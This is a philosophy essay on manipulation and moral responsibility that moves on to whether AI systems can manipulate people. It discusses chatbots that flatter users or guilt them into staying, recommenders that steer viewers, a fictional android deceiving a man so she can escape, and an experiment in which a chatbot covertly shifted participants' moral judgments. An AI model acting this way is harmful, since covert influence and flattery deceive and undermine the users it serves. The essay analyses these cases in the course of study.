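Gideon Yaffe's 2003 account begins with indoctrination rather than brain surgery. He imagines someone like Kaspar Hauser, a nineteenth-century German youth who said he had grown up in a dark cell. In Yaffe's story, someone shuts a child in a dark room from a very early age to make him entirely docile and unlikely ever to act against a particular monarch. Yaffe compares this prisoner with a counterpart who undergoes the same confinement and conditioning through misfortune.

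Both boys end up with the same pattern of response to reasons, meaning the same tendencies to notice some considerations, overlook others and act on what they notice. They differ in what would have happened if something had disturbed the process. Suppose each boy finds a book about kings who lost their thrones and starts having rebellious thoughts. The jailer will notice, take the book away and do whatever it takes to make his prisoner docile again. Nobody does this to the unlucky boy, who grows into a different man. Yaffe says that the jailer tracks the pattern he wants to produce, and that "fewer lives are available" to the prisoner as a result.

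This is meant to distinguish manipulation from determinism. If determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature allow each boy only one life. But a small change in the unlucky boy's circumstances would have led him to a different life, whereas the jailer would have responded to a similar change by steering the prisoner back to his original one. Yaffe concludes that indoctrination undermines freedom because it limits a person's responses more strictly than neutral causes do.

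Tracking requires power but not intention. Yaffe thinks that a monarch who is determined to prevent a prisoner's rescue, but has too little control over his servants to stop one, does not take away the prisoner's freedom. Yet a robotic tutor, in Yaffe's example, could track a pupil's pattern of responses without having intentions or being able to form them. This makes his account unusual among manipulator-focused views, and it is relevant to whether an AI could be a manipulator. It also weakens the idea that people are excused because of another's will. If a device with no will can do the same damage, the damage must come from the constant correction, and a very stable temperament might correct a person too.

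De Marco and Cyr raise two problems. One is that an account that depends on an online manipulator leaves out some of the clearest victims. They call a manipulator online if he monitors his victim after first intervening, is ready to intervene again, and could fairly reliably succeed. The jailer is online, but the psychologists who changed Sally were not. If the psychologists had all died as soon as they finished, she would seem no guiltier of killing George.

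A defender of Yaffe could answer that very able manipulators do their tracking in advance. Diana considers everything that might divert Ernie from her plan and chooses a zygote that will follow it anyway. If she died the next day, he would have no more lives available to him than if she had lived. This answer saves the account in Ernie's case, but only by relying on foresight that no human manipulator has.

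The other problem comes from a kind of case that Frankfurt introduced in 1969. A neuroscientist secretly monitors a man called Frank and will make him choose a certain option if he is not going to choose it himself. Frank chooses it himself, so the neuroscientist does nothing. Fewer lives are available to Frank than to other people, but many philosophers hold him responsible because he would have deliberated and chosen in the same way if nobody had been watching.

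Yaffe could add that the manipulator must actually intervene, as happens in all his examples. This requirement gives the right result about Frank. But it means that a shortage of available lives does not excuse anyone by itself, and Yaffe would have to explain why it excuses people only when someone has intervened.

### Intentions that take effect

Robyn Waller's account, from 2014, builds the intervention in. She holds that a person deserves less blame or praise for an act than she otherwise would if three things are true:

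1. Another agent effectively intends her to do it.
2. That agent brings it about by intervening.
3. She did not intentionally cause the agent to have this intention.

An intention is effective, at a minimum, if the intended act happens. Diana intends Ernie's theft and brings it about by creating his zygote, so he deserves less blame than Bernie. This holds whether or not she lives to see the theft. Frank remains fully responsible because the neuroscientist never intervened. The third condition covers people who arrange their own manipulation, as Beth would have done if she had signed up for the brainwashing to improve her grades.

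But ordinary influence can also satisfy these conditions. Suppose a friend tells Carl, who has given up snacks, that he seems cranky and should have a chocolate bar, and Carl eats one. The friend intended this and made it happen, so the conditions imply that Carl is less to blame for breaking his resolution. Waller points out that the reduction might be very small, but De Marco and Cyr object that nothing in her conditions makes it small for Carl and large for Ernie.

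Waller has suggested that Diana's intention covers much more, because designing Ernie's zygote settles everything he will ever do. De Marco and Cyr answer that Diana might care only about the theft and be indifferent to the rest of Ernie's life. That seems right, since Ernie would not be much more blameworthy for the theft if it were all she intended.

### Creativity

Eric Barnes tries to explain why another person's intention should matter. In his 2015 account, full freedom requires a kind of creativity. A person must be able, in the actual world or a nearby possible world, to act in a way that her community has not communicated to her. Someone who always follows custom can meet this condition if she could easily have done something nobody had suggested.

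Barnes says that a community communicates an act to a person when one of its members grasps the idea of the act, intends the person to grasp it too, and does something that conveys it. He counts Diana as part of Ernie's community because she directly shapes his development. On his view, Ernie's acts come from Diana roughly as a recited poem comes from its author. Bernie can have an idea that came from nobody else, even if determinism is true.

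This explanation is appealing because people value being the author of some of their own conduct. But it depends on the claim that Diana communicates with Ernie by making a zygote. Barnes denies that a person communicates an idea by dropping hints and waiting for someone to work it out, or by pointing to a sign that somebody else put up. De Marco and Cyr do not see how he could exclude these cases and still include Diana's. Frank's case is not a problem for Barnes, because the neuroscientist in it does nothing and so communicates nothing.

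### Being someone's tool

Marcela Herdova (2021) argues that Ernie is neither free nor responsible because he is Diana's tool. She does not define a tool, but lists features that typically contribute to being one:

- The user covertly ensures, without consent and not just by omission, that the person acts in certain ways.
- The user has a stake in the person's acting in those ways.
- Without the user's intentional contribution, the person would not have acted in those ways or had the same psychology, and might not have existed.
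- If the user had wanted something else, the person would have done that instead.
- The user bypasses the person's reason, arranges matters so that reason recommends only one course, or gives the person exactly the rational faculties that suit the user.
- The relationship runs one way, so the person does not shape the user in return.

On Herdova's account, Ernie and Sally both have every feature that makes someone a tool. Herdova also answers Vihvelin's dilemma about whether being a tool is a good reason to excuse someone. She accepts that it is and infers that Ernie differs from Bernie. Since having more of the features makes someone more of a tool, she can allow for degrees of responsibility.

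But the features do not seem to matter equally. De Marco and Cyr point out that when a manipulator flashes hidden snack messages at Carl, every feature except the third is present. Few people would excuse Carl, so having most of the features is not enough to excuse someone, and Herdova does not say how much each one counts.

### The causal source of an act

In 2017, Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias proposed that a responsible person must be the causal source of her act. They rely on the interventionist theory of causation, on which one thing causes another if changing the first and leaving everything else alone would change the second. For example, the position of a switch is a cause of a lamp's light if flipping the switch would reliably change whether the lamp is lit.

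Causal relations of this kind can be stronger or weaker in two respects, which Tierney and David Glick call reliability and stability. An expert darts player's decision about where to aim is a reliable cause of where the dart lands, because if she had aimed elsewhere, it would have landed elsewhere. A beginner's decision is much less reliable. A causal relation is more stable the more it would hold under different circumstances. Without a doctor nearby, a shot in the leg and a shot in the heart can both kill, but medical help would be much more likely to save the person shot in the leg, so the shot in the heart is the more stable cause of death.

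Deery and Nahmias say that one cause has a stronger relation to an effect than another if the relation is both more reliable and more stable. The causal source of an act is the earlier factor with the strongest relation to it. They hold that an agent is free and responsible in the ordinary way only if the source of her act is her own psychology, including the capacities that compatibilists care about.

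To show that Ernie is not the source of what he does, they imagine that just after he decides to steal, his sister texts him that she has landed on Mars. He is so proud that he forgets about the theft and walks away. When he decided, Ernie could not have taken into account a message that had not arrived. Diana would have foreseen the message and created a zygote that led to the theft anyway. Her decision is therefore a more stable cause of the theft than his. Bernie has no such designer, so his own decision is the source of his theft.

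This account explains better than the others why a manipulator differs from blind causes. Many events before Bernie's birth contributed to his theft, but slight changes in the world would have broken the connection between any one of them and the theft. De Marco notes that the account can even apply to some cases without a manipulator, if some earlier event is connected firmly enough to the act.

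But the account probably does not cover human manipulators. Tierney and Glick compare a mob boss who orders a murder with the hitman who carries it out. The boss's decision is the more stable cause, but the hitman's is more reliable, because he chooses when and how the victim dies. Neither decision has the stronger causal relation to the killing overall. Sally's psychologists wanted George dead, and Sally chose the time and the method, so on this reasoning they are not the source of the killing. De Marco and Cyr see this as a difficulty for most of the standard cases.

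### Killings that nobody planned

De Marco and Cyr test these views with new versions of Sally's story in which the manipulators get a result they did not intend. In one, a neighbour called Henry sees Sally disposing of George's body, so she kills him as well. The psychologists had planned only George's death and could not have foreseen Henry's. In another, the psychologists are slightly incompetent, and Sally kills Henry instead of George. In a third, they mean to alter a woman named Hallie so that she will kill her neighbour, but they go to the wrong address and alter Sally, who kills George.

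Someone who excuses Sally for the original murder will probably excuse her for all of these. Yet nothing reduces her blame for killing the witness on Waller's view, because nobody else intended it, or on Barnes's, because nobody communicated it to her. On both views, she is less to blame for the original murder than for killing the witness, though she committed both on the same day and from the same implanted values. Herdova's view has a similar problem, because the psychologists had no interest in Henry's death and did nothing to ensure it.

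A theorist could say instead that an agent is less to blame the more the act resembles what the manipulator intended. That might cover the witness's death, which at least resembles George's. It does not cover a version in which the psychologists wanted their subject to bake a pie for a neighbour but produced a murderer by mistake.

Yaffe's account does better here because it concerns patterns of response rather than particular acts. Psychologists who set out to make Sally respond to reasons as Chuck does have arguably tracked the tendencies that led her to kill the witness. But this answer doesn't work for the pie or the visit to the wrong address. Deery and Nahmias might say that a manipulator can be the source of an act he did not intend, just as someone who runs the hot tap in the kitchen can be the source of another person's cold shower. How much this helps depends on how easily events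 could have gone differently.

Luck is a particular problem for Deery and Nahmias. De Marco and Cyr describe a beginner in neurosurgery who tries to turn Nelida, a woman as sweet as Sally, into a killer. The operation works, and she kills her neighbour Juan. When he tries it on others, most of them die, and the survivors develop symptoms such as an obsession with petting penguins. The slightest change would have ruined Nelida's operation too, so the surgeon's decision is an unstable cause of Juan's death. Nelida's own decision is a much more stable cause, which makes her the source of the killing on Deery and Nahmias's account. They would therefore have to blame her, though she seems no more blameworthy than Sally.

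They accept this result about a similar case, citing experiments in which people excuse victims less when the manipulator did not intend the outcome. De Marco and Cyr reply that one of these studies, by Jonathan Phillips and Alex Shaw, found only a small difference in blame and did not involve radical changes of character. Nelida's case is not a problem for Waller, because on the broader reading, an intention that succeeds by luck still counts as effective.

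In a last pair of cases, Mac is driving a truck that carries a machine for remaking people's values by radio. A bump in the road knocks a coffee cup onto the button just as the machine is pointing at Claudia, a passenger on a nearby bus, and she goes home and kills her neighbour. In one version, Mac was on his way to use the machine on someone else, and the accident depends on so many details that Claudia's own decision is the source of the killing. In the other, he was on his way to use it on Claudia. He would have done so at her house if the accident had not happened, so his decision is a stable cause of what she did. De Marco and Cyr find it strange that Claudia's blame should depend on whom Mac was driving to see, when the machine did the same thing to her in both versions.

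All these cases involve an adult whose values change suddenly, and a bypassing theorist can excuse her regardless of what the manipulator intended, foresaw or could have prevented. The cases therefore count against using another agent's control to explain why Sally is innocent. They do not show that such control is irrelevant to Ernie's case, and De Marco and Cyr do not think the approach is bound to fail.

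A compatibilist could accept both explanations, and excuse Sally and Natalie because of bypassing and Ernie because of Diana. That would fit more judgments than either view alone, but Pereboom could reply that he explains all three cases with one idea, that factors beyond the agents' control determined what they did. The compatibilist would need a reason, other than the wish to excuse Ernie, to care about control by others. Garnett (2015), in *Freedom and Indoctrination*, offers one. He thinks we need the concept of social autonomy, a kind of freedom, to understand what is wrong with ordinary indoctrination, and he argues that it also explains what goes wrong in the more fanciful cases.

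### Liu's machine

Xiaofei Liu defends manipulator-focused views by denying that natural-force cases count against them. In his version of such a case, Plum grows up surrounded by radio signals sent out at random by a machine that nobody designed or controls. The signals act on Plum's senses, giving him his character and values and prompting particular thoughts in particular situations. As it happens, he thinks like an ordinary person and meets all the usual compatibilist conditions. He plans to kill White and does so.

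Liu sees no relevant difference between this Plum and an ordinary person in a deterministic world, and concludes that Plum is responsible. The case poses no problem for manipulator-focused theorists, but Liu argues that it leaves bypassing theorists with two bad options. If they excuse Plum because the signals bypassed his capacities, they must say that determinism bypasses everyone's capacities, and so give up compatibilism. If they blame him, they must also blame a Plum who receives the same signals from a manipulator, and so take the hard line.

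De Marco replies that the story covers two different cases. In the strong version, the signals suddenly replace Plum's values, which would have ruled out murder, just as the psychologists replaced Sally's. A bypassing theorist can excuse Plum and remain a compatibilist, because determinism does not put ordinary people through such sudden changes in their values.

In the weak version, the signals only prompt Plum to see his situation in a certain way. Liu compares them to provoking words from a friend. Plum can still assess what occurs to him, so a bypassing theorist can blame him equally whether or not a manipulator sends the signals. Few people would find this hard to accept. Liu's dilemma seems to work only because he relies on a different version for each option. The strong version also remains a problem for manipulator-focused theorists, since Plum seems innocent in it and nobody is controlling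 him.

Liu's argument is stronger if the signals act on Plum gradually from childhood. Plum is then much like Bernie with an odd upbringing, and it is not obvious why random signals should excuse him if random encounters with people would not. De Marco suggests that a bypassing theorist can also handle a lifetime of strong signals, by excusing Plum for what he does after each upheaval. But if the upheavals came every few days, Plum would have no values he had held for many years, so he would not satisfy Mele's first clause.

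### Whether a manipulated person acts at all

Some soft-liners hold that direct manipulation of the brain takes away more than responsibility. On their view, Plum in Case 1 does not even perform an action. Demetriou (2010), in *The Soft-Line Solution to Pereboom's Four-Case Argument*, defends this claim against the older wording, with its moment-to-moment control. (Demetriou is the same philosopher as Kristin Mickelson, who later argued that the zygote argument is invalid.)

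Demetriou asks whether Plum or the neuroscientists control Plum's states, and goes through the possible answers. If his own states and their button-pressing would each have been enough to produce the murder, he would have killed White without them, and he seems responsible. He also seems responsible if they act like a prosthesis, passing on whatever his earlier states would have caused anyway. If they change the signals so that he does something he would not otherwise have done, he seems innocent, but he is no longer regulating his own behaviour and so fails the compatibilists' own conditions. Demetriou thinks the same dilemma arises if Plum and the neuroscientists are each only part of the cause. She concludes that no version of the case shows a man who governs himself and is still innocent.

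Demetriou calls the kind of control that makes Plum seem innocent "suppressive manipulation". Under it, Plum's states follow one another in a sensible order, but none produces the next, like the frames of a film. He might have the same experiences as an ordinary murderer, but she denies that he is an agent.

Demetriou's argument is strong against neuroscientists who produce all of Plum's reasoning. It is weaker if they only add a push to reasoning already under way, as Matheson suggests. She would say that Plum does not regulate himself if he would have acted otherwise when left alone. But a man who kills after receiving bad news would also have acted otherwise without it, and his thoughts still lead from one to the next.

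In *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, Andrei Buckareff applies a related idea to the newer wording, which involves a single press of a button. He begins with Donald Davidson's example of a climber who wants to be rid of the man on his rope and knows that he could let go. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire caused this, but he did not let go intentionally, because the desire caused it in the wrong way.

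Another agent can also intervene between a person's intention and his movement. Christopher Peacocke imagined a neurophysiologist who reads a person's intentions and produces the nerve impulses needed to carry them out. The person's arm moves as he intended, but only because the neurophysiologist decided that it should. The philosopher John Bishop called this heteromesial deviance, meaning that the causal path from intention to movement runs through someone else's intentional action.

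Buckareff argues that the neuroscientists guide Plum's decision to kill White in his place. On Buckareff's theory, a person acts intentionally only if they form an intention in response to reasons and guide the process until they have carried it out. Plum forms his own intention to make up his mind about White, but the neuroscientists then intervene to guarantee that he decides to kill her. The problem is their guidance and not determinism, so it would remain even if their intervention made the decision only very likely. A prosthetic device that replaced damaged brain tissue would not raise this problem, because it would serve Plum's own aims.

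Pereboom can repeat his point about disappointing news, since a man whom his team's defeat has made more selfish still acts intentionally. Buckareff answers that nobody in such a case has intervened to produce a particular outcome, knowing that it will follow. But suppose that a rival who knows Plum very well tells him the score at exactly the right moment, certain that the news will lead him to kill White. Few people would deny that Plum kills her intentionally. Buckareff could say that the rival influences Plum by telling him something instead of acting directly on his neurons. But then the route into Plum's mind matters at least as much as the other agent's intention, and a bypassing theorist would agree.

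Buckareff limits his claim to Case 1. He sets aside Cases 2 and 3 and the zygote argument, where he has some sympathy with soft-line replies and also finds McKenna's hard line attractive. Buckareff concedes that Pereboom could start the argument from Case 2, but thinks it would then lose most of its intuitive force.

These arguments also do not apply to Sally or Ernie. The psychologists finished before Sally woke, and she then formed a plan to kill George and carried it out herself. Each step in Ernie's reasoning leads to the next, just as in Bernie's, and Diana does nothing while he makes up his mind.

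## Whether an AI without intentions can manipulate

Diana wanted the theft, and Beth's professor wanted Beth to study. Most manipulator-focused views excuse the victim because of what the manipulator intended, although Yaffe allowed for a robotic tutor without intentions. An AI system that talks with someone every day may be more like the tutor than the professor. Its developers train it, which makes behavior that earned a high score more likely to recur. The score may come from people who rate its answers, or from how long users stay.

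Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) explain in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* how training could produce manipulative behaviour that nobody designed. A chatbot might learn to sound authoritative if a confident tone wins over the people who rate its answers, even when the answers are wrong. A video service scored on watch time might learn to steer viewers into a long series, because people who have already spent hours on something are reluctant to stop.

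Whether an AI's influence counts as manipulation does not settle whether the person it influences is excused. Someone manipulates Carl with hidden messages, yet few people would excuse him for eating a snack, while nobody manipulated Natalie. The question still matters on manipulator-focused views, and it affects whether anyone else is to blame.

### Accounts that require an intention

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. Robert Noggle developed another influential account, on which a manipulator intends to give someone a faulty belief, desire or emotion. A fraudster who texts a parent while posing as their child satisfies both definitions, even if an AI wrote the message. If a chatbot has no intentions and learns to win trust by flattery without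 anyone planning it, neither definition applies.

Marcia Baron's account is less demanding. She thinks a manipulator must intend to get someone to do something and be reckless about how, but need not realise that she has this intention. This covers some people who leave the choice of method to a machine. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, describes software that tests several versions of a web page and automatically installs the most effective one. That version may include a "dark pattern", a design that misleads customers or wears them down. The page's owner did not mean to trick anyone, but he wanted sales and did not care how he got them, so he could be a manipulator on Baron's account.

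*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that when a system has no intentions of its own, one can be imputed to it from what the designer or user intends, from the product's purpose, or from the system's foreseeable effects. Treating foreseeable effects as intended nearly gives up the requirement that manipulation be intentional, because people can foresee effects without intending them, as a brewer foresees hangovers.

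Behaviour that looks calculated can lead people to assume an intention that may not exist. The Tyee's *AI Chatbot Might Be Manipulating Behaviour* (2026) describes chatbots that make users feel guilty for trying to say goodbye, and calls such strategies deliberate. Someone may have written the guilt appeals into the chatbots' instructions. But training may instead have reinforced them because conversations that contained them lasted longer, and a user would see the same words in either case.

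The system might also have an intention of its own. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective, which does not imply that it has a mind. One of them, Henry Ashton, has proposed a more detailed test, under which a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. Foresight is difficult to check in a language model, because its picture of the world is not stored where researchers can easily read it. Researchers are still working on the problem. *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (2026), for example, is about measuring "functional intentionality" in AI systems. If a chatbot did plan to change what its user cares about, the accounts that require an intention could apply to it directly.

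### Manipulation without an intention

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several possible responses to systems that influence people in ways nobody intended. We could deny that manipulation requires any state of mind, hold that it does and conclude that these systems do not manipulate, or say that they manipulate only in a looser sense. Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson compare this looser sense to saying that a crime scene "suggests" what happened, without meaning that the scene has thoughts. Their chapter "Manipulative Machines", in Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), examines all these options and develops an account on which manipulation does not require intention.

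Some accounts, such as Anne Barnhill's, define manipulation by its effect on the target. Barnhill describes it as directly influencing someone's beliefs, desires or emotions so that they fall short of the ideals for such states, in ways that are typically not in the person's interest. Without a further condition, this definition covers too much. In one example, Daniel has recently left a destructive relationship in which he and his partner drank heavily. In a shop he sees a stranger who looks like his ex, longs for the excitement they shared, and wants to buy alcohol. The stranger has affected Daniel's desires for the worse, but has not manipulated him.

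Pepp and colleagues therefore add that a behaviour or feature manipulates someone only if it occurs partly because it tends to influence them, or others relevantly like them, in that way. The stranger's face does not meet this condition, because its effect on people like Daniel does not explain why it looks as it does. The case would meet the condition if a bar had hired the stranger to stand outside because he resembled Daniel's ex.

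An algorithm can satisfy this condition without anyone planning the effect. *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (Cardiff University, 2024), a summary for general readers by the same philosophers, describes an imagined engineer at Instagram who wants to show people videos and advertisements that interest them, and measures interest by viewing time and clicks. After training, the algorithm shows users in the United States far-right videos urging insurrection, along with advertisements for guns. Some viewers sympathise with the videos, while others are repelled but keep watching. The engineer did not expect any of this. The algorithm shows the videos partly because they get people to watch more than they would rationally have chosen to, so on this account it manipulates them.

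The algorithm shows the videos because they hold attention, much as animals have hearts because hearts pump blood. Hearts also make a noise, but the noise doesn't explain why animals have them. Similarly, if some viewers come to admire political violence, that change doesn't explain why the algorithm shows the videos unless it helped to keep them watching. So an algorithm could manipulate people into watching without manipulating them into their new values.

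Pepp and colleagues think the most promising defence of this concept of manipulation is that it would be more useful, because it would identify sources of systematic influence that lawmakers could regulate without having to judge anyone's state of mind. They do not insist that people already use the word this way. Their defence is a good reason to group the algorithm with Beth's professor for regulation, but a weaker reason to do so when deciding whom to blame, since the professor could have understood that he was wronging Beth.

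Michael Klenk's indifference view does not require a manipulator to have intentions. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) defines manipulation as influence that has a goal but whose means are not chosen in order to reveal reasons to the target. The goal can be a function, so YouTube's "watch next" feature can have the goal of keeping people watching, regardless of what its engineers intended. Klenk regards the feature as manipulative because it does not select videos in order to show viewers reasons to watch them.

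Klenk also considers a politician manipulative if she gives voters sound arguments only because she expects them to win the election. This is harder to accept if we focus on the voters, who have heard good reasons and responded to them. Klenk himself worries that every generative AI system might turn out to be manipulative. He suggests comparing a system's output with what it would have produced if it had aimed to reveal reasons, and treating a discrepancy as a sign of manipulation. The test is promising for flattery, since a chatbot that aimed to help a user judge his business plan would presumably mention the plan's flaws.

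### People manipulated by nobody

In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk (2022) treats who manipulates and who has been manipulated as separate questions. He proposes that behaviour is manipulated if and only if, and because, an injustice explains it in the right way, where an injustice is the violation of a right or entitlement, however minor.

Klenk's main example comes from the film *Ex Machina*, in which an android, Ava, pretends to love an engineer, Caleb, so that he will help her escape, and then leaves him to die. Klenk thinks that Caleb was manipulated whether or not Ava has intentions, because her conduct violated his right not to be seduced in this way. The injustice has to be more than a distant cause. In an example from David Enoch, a kidnapper locks a woman in a cellar that contains a piano, and she comes to love playing it. Her passion is not manipulated, although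 it would not have arisen without the kidnapping. Klenk suggests that she would have developed the same passion in similar circumstances without the injustice.

Klenk's account can therefore apply to someone whose values a chatbot has changed by accident, if the change wronged him. It does not apply to Natalie, because a storm cannot violate anyone's rights. But the account seems too broad. Klenk concludes that a city manipulates some of its residents when its low underpasses keep them from reaching a public beach. These residents seem more like Hobbes's prisoner in a locked cell, since they still want to go to the beach and the underpasses stop them.

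The account also depends on what people are entitled to. Klenk assumes for the sake of argument that we are entitled to truth, so a recommender system that makes falsehoods more believable can manipulate us. It is less clear whether people are entitled to keep their values. Klenk accepts that if people can be manipulated without a manipulator, there may be nobody to hold responsible, but he thinks we should still ask what the inventors and deployers of the technology are answerable for.

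### Incentive and harm

In 2023, Carroll and colleagues identified four features that a definition of manipulation might include: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They found difficulties with each and did not settle on one definition.

A system has an incentive to change people if doing so would raise the score it receives in training. The incentive can grow when developers add up the score over a longer period. A recommender system cannot get anyone addicted with a single video, but it might over months. An incentive does not guarantee manipulation, because the system may never learn to act on it. Manipulation does not strictly require an incentive either, since an untrained system could behave manipulatively by chance, though this is very unlikely.

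To judge whether a system harmed someone by changing his values, we need a comparison, because people's values change anyway and many changes are good. One proposal is to compare how a user changed with how he would have changed without the system. But it is unclear whether "without the system" means using a competitor's product, seeing random recommendations or staying offline. Tappin (2026) argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that we should likewise compare flattering chatbots with whatever they replace, which for the average person is probably not an advice columnist or an AI instructed to condemn him. Even with the right comparison, people will disagree about which changes are harmful. If someone becomes less devoted to his career after months of talking to a chatbot, his employer might consider the change harmful while his wife welcomes it.

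### Hidden source, aim, method and effect

Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. They argue that a person who knows about an influence is being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they do not. Klenk's examples count against this. An estate agent fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies, and buyers warm to the house even though they know exactly why the smell is there. A company makes cancelling a subscription so tedious that customers give up, though they can see what it is doing. Both cases seem manipulative without being coercion in the ordinary sense. Klenk also objects on moral grounds that defining manipulation as hidden encourages us to train victims to spot it when we should be regulating the people who do it.

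Covertness still matters because people find it harder to resist influence they do not notice. But four things can be covert, and telling users that they are talking to an AI reveals only one.

The source of influence is hidden when someone mistakes a chatbot for a human. A notice that it is an AI corrects the mistake, although the user may still not know which company or advertiser is behind it.

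An influence has a hidden aim when its target does not know what it is for. Some philosophers think manipulation requires a hidden aim, but a teenager can manipulate by nagging for a new phone while being open about wanting it. A user may know that he is talking to an AI but not that its operator earns more the longer he stays. If nobody is trying to influence him, the closest thing to a hidden aim is the score that the developers used in training, which they could publish.

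**The method** is hidden when the target does not know how the influence works on him. It can easily stay hidden even after a warning, since someone may know that chatbots tend to flatter and still be unable to tell whether a particular compliment is flattery. Carroll and colleagues point out that even the designers may not understand the strategies their systems have learned. Recent definitions emphasise this ignorance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which presents an interface for exposing manipulative tactics in language models, regards manipulation as most dangerous when people do not fully realise how or why their judgment is being shaped.

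The effect is hidden when a person does not notice that he has changed. A notice about AI does not prevent this, and slow changes are especially easy to miss. Beth, by contrast, noticed the effect but knew nothing about its source, aim or method. Researchers cannot simply ask users whether a chatbot has changed them, because the question may prompt them to say yes.

### Three ways an AI can change a user's values

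Suppose that over a year Omar comes to care less about his friends and more about his conversations with a chatbot. This change could have happened in three ways.

- **Chosen change:** The operator wants users to care less about their friends, because lonely users keep paying, and has the chatbot trained to bring this about.
- **Rewarded change:** The operator wants only long conversations. During training, replies that made users slightly less interested in their friends led to longer conversations, so training made such replies more common. Nobody chose this or noticed it.
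- **By-product change:** The developers score the chatbot only on the accuracy of its answers. Omar used to ask his friends for advice and now asks the chatbot, so he sees them less and gradually stops caring about them. His friendships never affected the score.

The table shows who manipulates Omar on each account, if the influence is covert and harmful and impairs his judgment, and if any operator who aims at the change knows this.

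| Account | Chosen change | Rewarded change | By-product change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susser and colleagues, or Noggle: an intention to exploit or mislead | The operator | Nobody | Nobody |
| Baron: an intention to get someone to do something, with recklessness about how | The operator | The operator, if reckless about how the chatbot keeps people talking | Nobody |
| Pepp and colleagues: behaviour that occurs partly because of its influence | The operator and the chatbot | The chatbot | Nobody |
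| Klenk: influence with a goal, chosen without regard to revealing reasons | The operator and the chatbot | The chatbot | Nobody |
| Klenk: behaviour that an injustice explains | Omar is manipulated if the change wronged him | The same | The same |
| Carroll and colleagues, if a definition includes all four features | The chatbot, if it plans the change | The chatbot, if it plans the change | Nobody |

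The accounts disagree most about rewarded change, which is also the hardest to identify. Even if a chatbot had an incentive to weaken Omar's friendships, that incentive may never have affected its training. The developers would have to show that replies that weaken users' friendships became more common because they had that effect. They could retrain the system with a score that no longer rewards the effect and see whether the replies become rarer. Outsiders usually cannot run this experiment because they lack access to the system.

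Rewarded and by-product changes can also occur together. A con artist who charms a widow out of her savings may leave her cynical about everyone she meets. He manipulated her into handing over the money but not into cynicism, which gained him nothing. Similarly, a chatbot might manipulate Omar into talking for hours, and those hours might change his values in ways that never affected its score.

On most of these accounts, whether Omar was manipulated depends on facts about training that make no difference to his experience. De Marco and Cyr found it strange that Claudia's blame should depend on whom Mac was driving to see when the machine went off. It would be equally strange if Omar's blame for neglecting a friend depended on how the developers had calculated a score.

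## What experiments and usage data show about AI changing people's values

Omar is an invented case, and no researcher seems to have followed real users for a year to see whether a chatbot changed what they cared about. Researchers have run short experiments, a few weeks-long trials, and an analysis of 1.5 million real conversations. Most of this work concerns opinions or single judgments, which can change while a person's values stay the same.

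*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) divides what people want into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. A nurse might want another hour in bed, plan to reach the ward by seven, think of herself as someone who doesn't let colleagues down, and care more about kindness than wealth. An advertisement that sells her a coffee affects only the first layer, whereas Beth's professor affected the deeper ones.

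Every layer of a person's values also changes in ordinary life, so researchers need a comparison group that had the same experiences without the AI to show that the AI caused a change.

### Moral ratings after a five-minute chat

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could steer people's moral judgments without revealing its aim. Fifty-three young adults recruited at the University of Hong Kong completed eight short rounds. In each, they read about a wrongdoing, such as a manager promoting a relative despite her poor work, and rated how immoral it was from 1 to 9.

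In four of the rounds, participants then discussed the wrongdoing with a chatbot for five minutes. The chatbot was instructed to make ratings above 5 more lenient and ratings below 5 stricter, with the direction chosen at random for ratings of exactly 5. It was told to use questions and comparisons, for example by raising harm that the participant had overlooked or pressure that the wrongdoer might have been under, and never to say which way it was pushing. In the other four rounds, participants chatted about something unrelated, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

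Participants rated each wrongdoing again at the end of the round, and 47 of them rated the wrongdoings once more after 14 to 16 days. The table shows the average ratings of the 26 people who completed the follow-up and whom the chatbot had pushed in both directions.

| Chatbot's aim | Before the chat | Just after | About two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter ratings | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
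| More lenient ratings | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| None (unrelated chat) | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

The stricter push moved people by more than a point and the lenient push by about half a point. Among the 47 people who completed the follow-up, the lenient push lowered the average rating from 7.48 to 6.98 and then to 6.81. These raw shifts are a better guide than the standardised effect sizes, because the abstract and the main text give different figures for the largest one. The abstract also describes the effect as growing over the two weeks, but the later two ratings did not differ significantly in either direction.

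The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, but people who give an extreme rating tend to give a more moderate one next time even without persuasion. Teng and colleagues therefore compared the discussed cases with undiscussed ones that had started on the same side of the midpoint. Just after the chat, only the discussed cases had moved, so the conversation probably caused the immediate shift. Over the next two weeks, however, the undiscussed cases that had started high also fell, so the lasting part of the lenient shift is less certain than the immediate part.

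It is also unclear whether anyone's values changed. A participant might judge the manager less harshly because the chatbot suggested that he was under pressure, and still care about fairness as much as before. Participants' views on punishment moved slightly in the intended direction immediately after the chats, but this overall effect had gone two weeks later. The only significant change in either direction was a delayed rise in the punishment people wanted after the chatbot pushed them to be stricter. Teng and colleagues reply that they instructed the chatbot to change immorality ratings, and that punishment is a separate kind of response. Either way, a rating of a fictional manager is not evidence of how someone would treat a real one.

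After each round, participants rated the persuasive chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the one that chatted about pets. Teng and colleagues conclude from this that participants were unaware of the influence. But someone could notice that a chatbot kept making excuses for the manager and still like it. A better test would have been to ask participants at the end what they thought the chatbot was trying to do.

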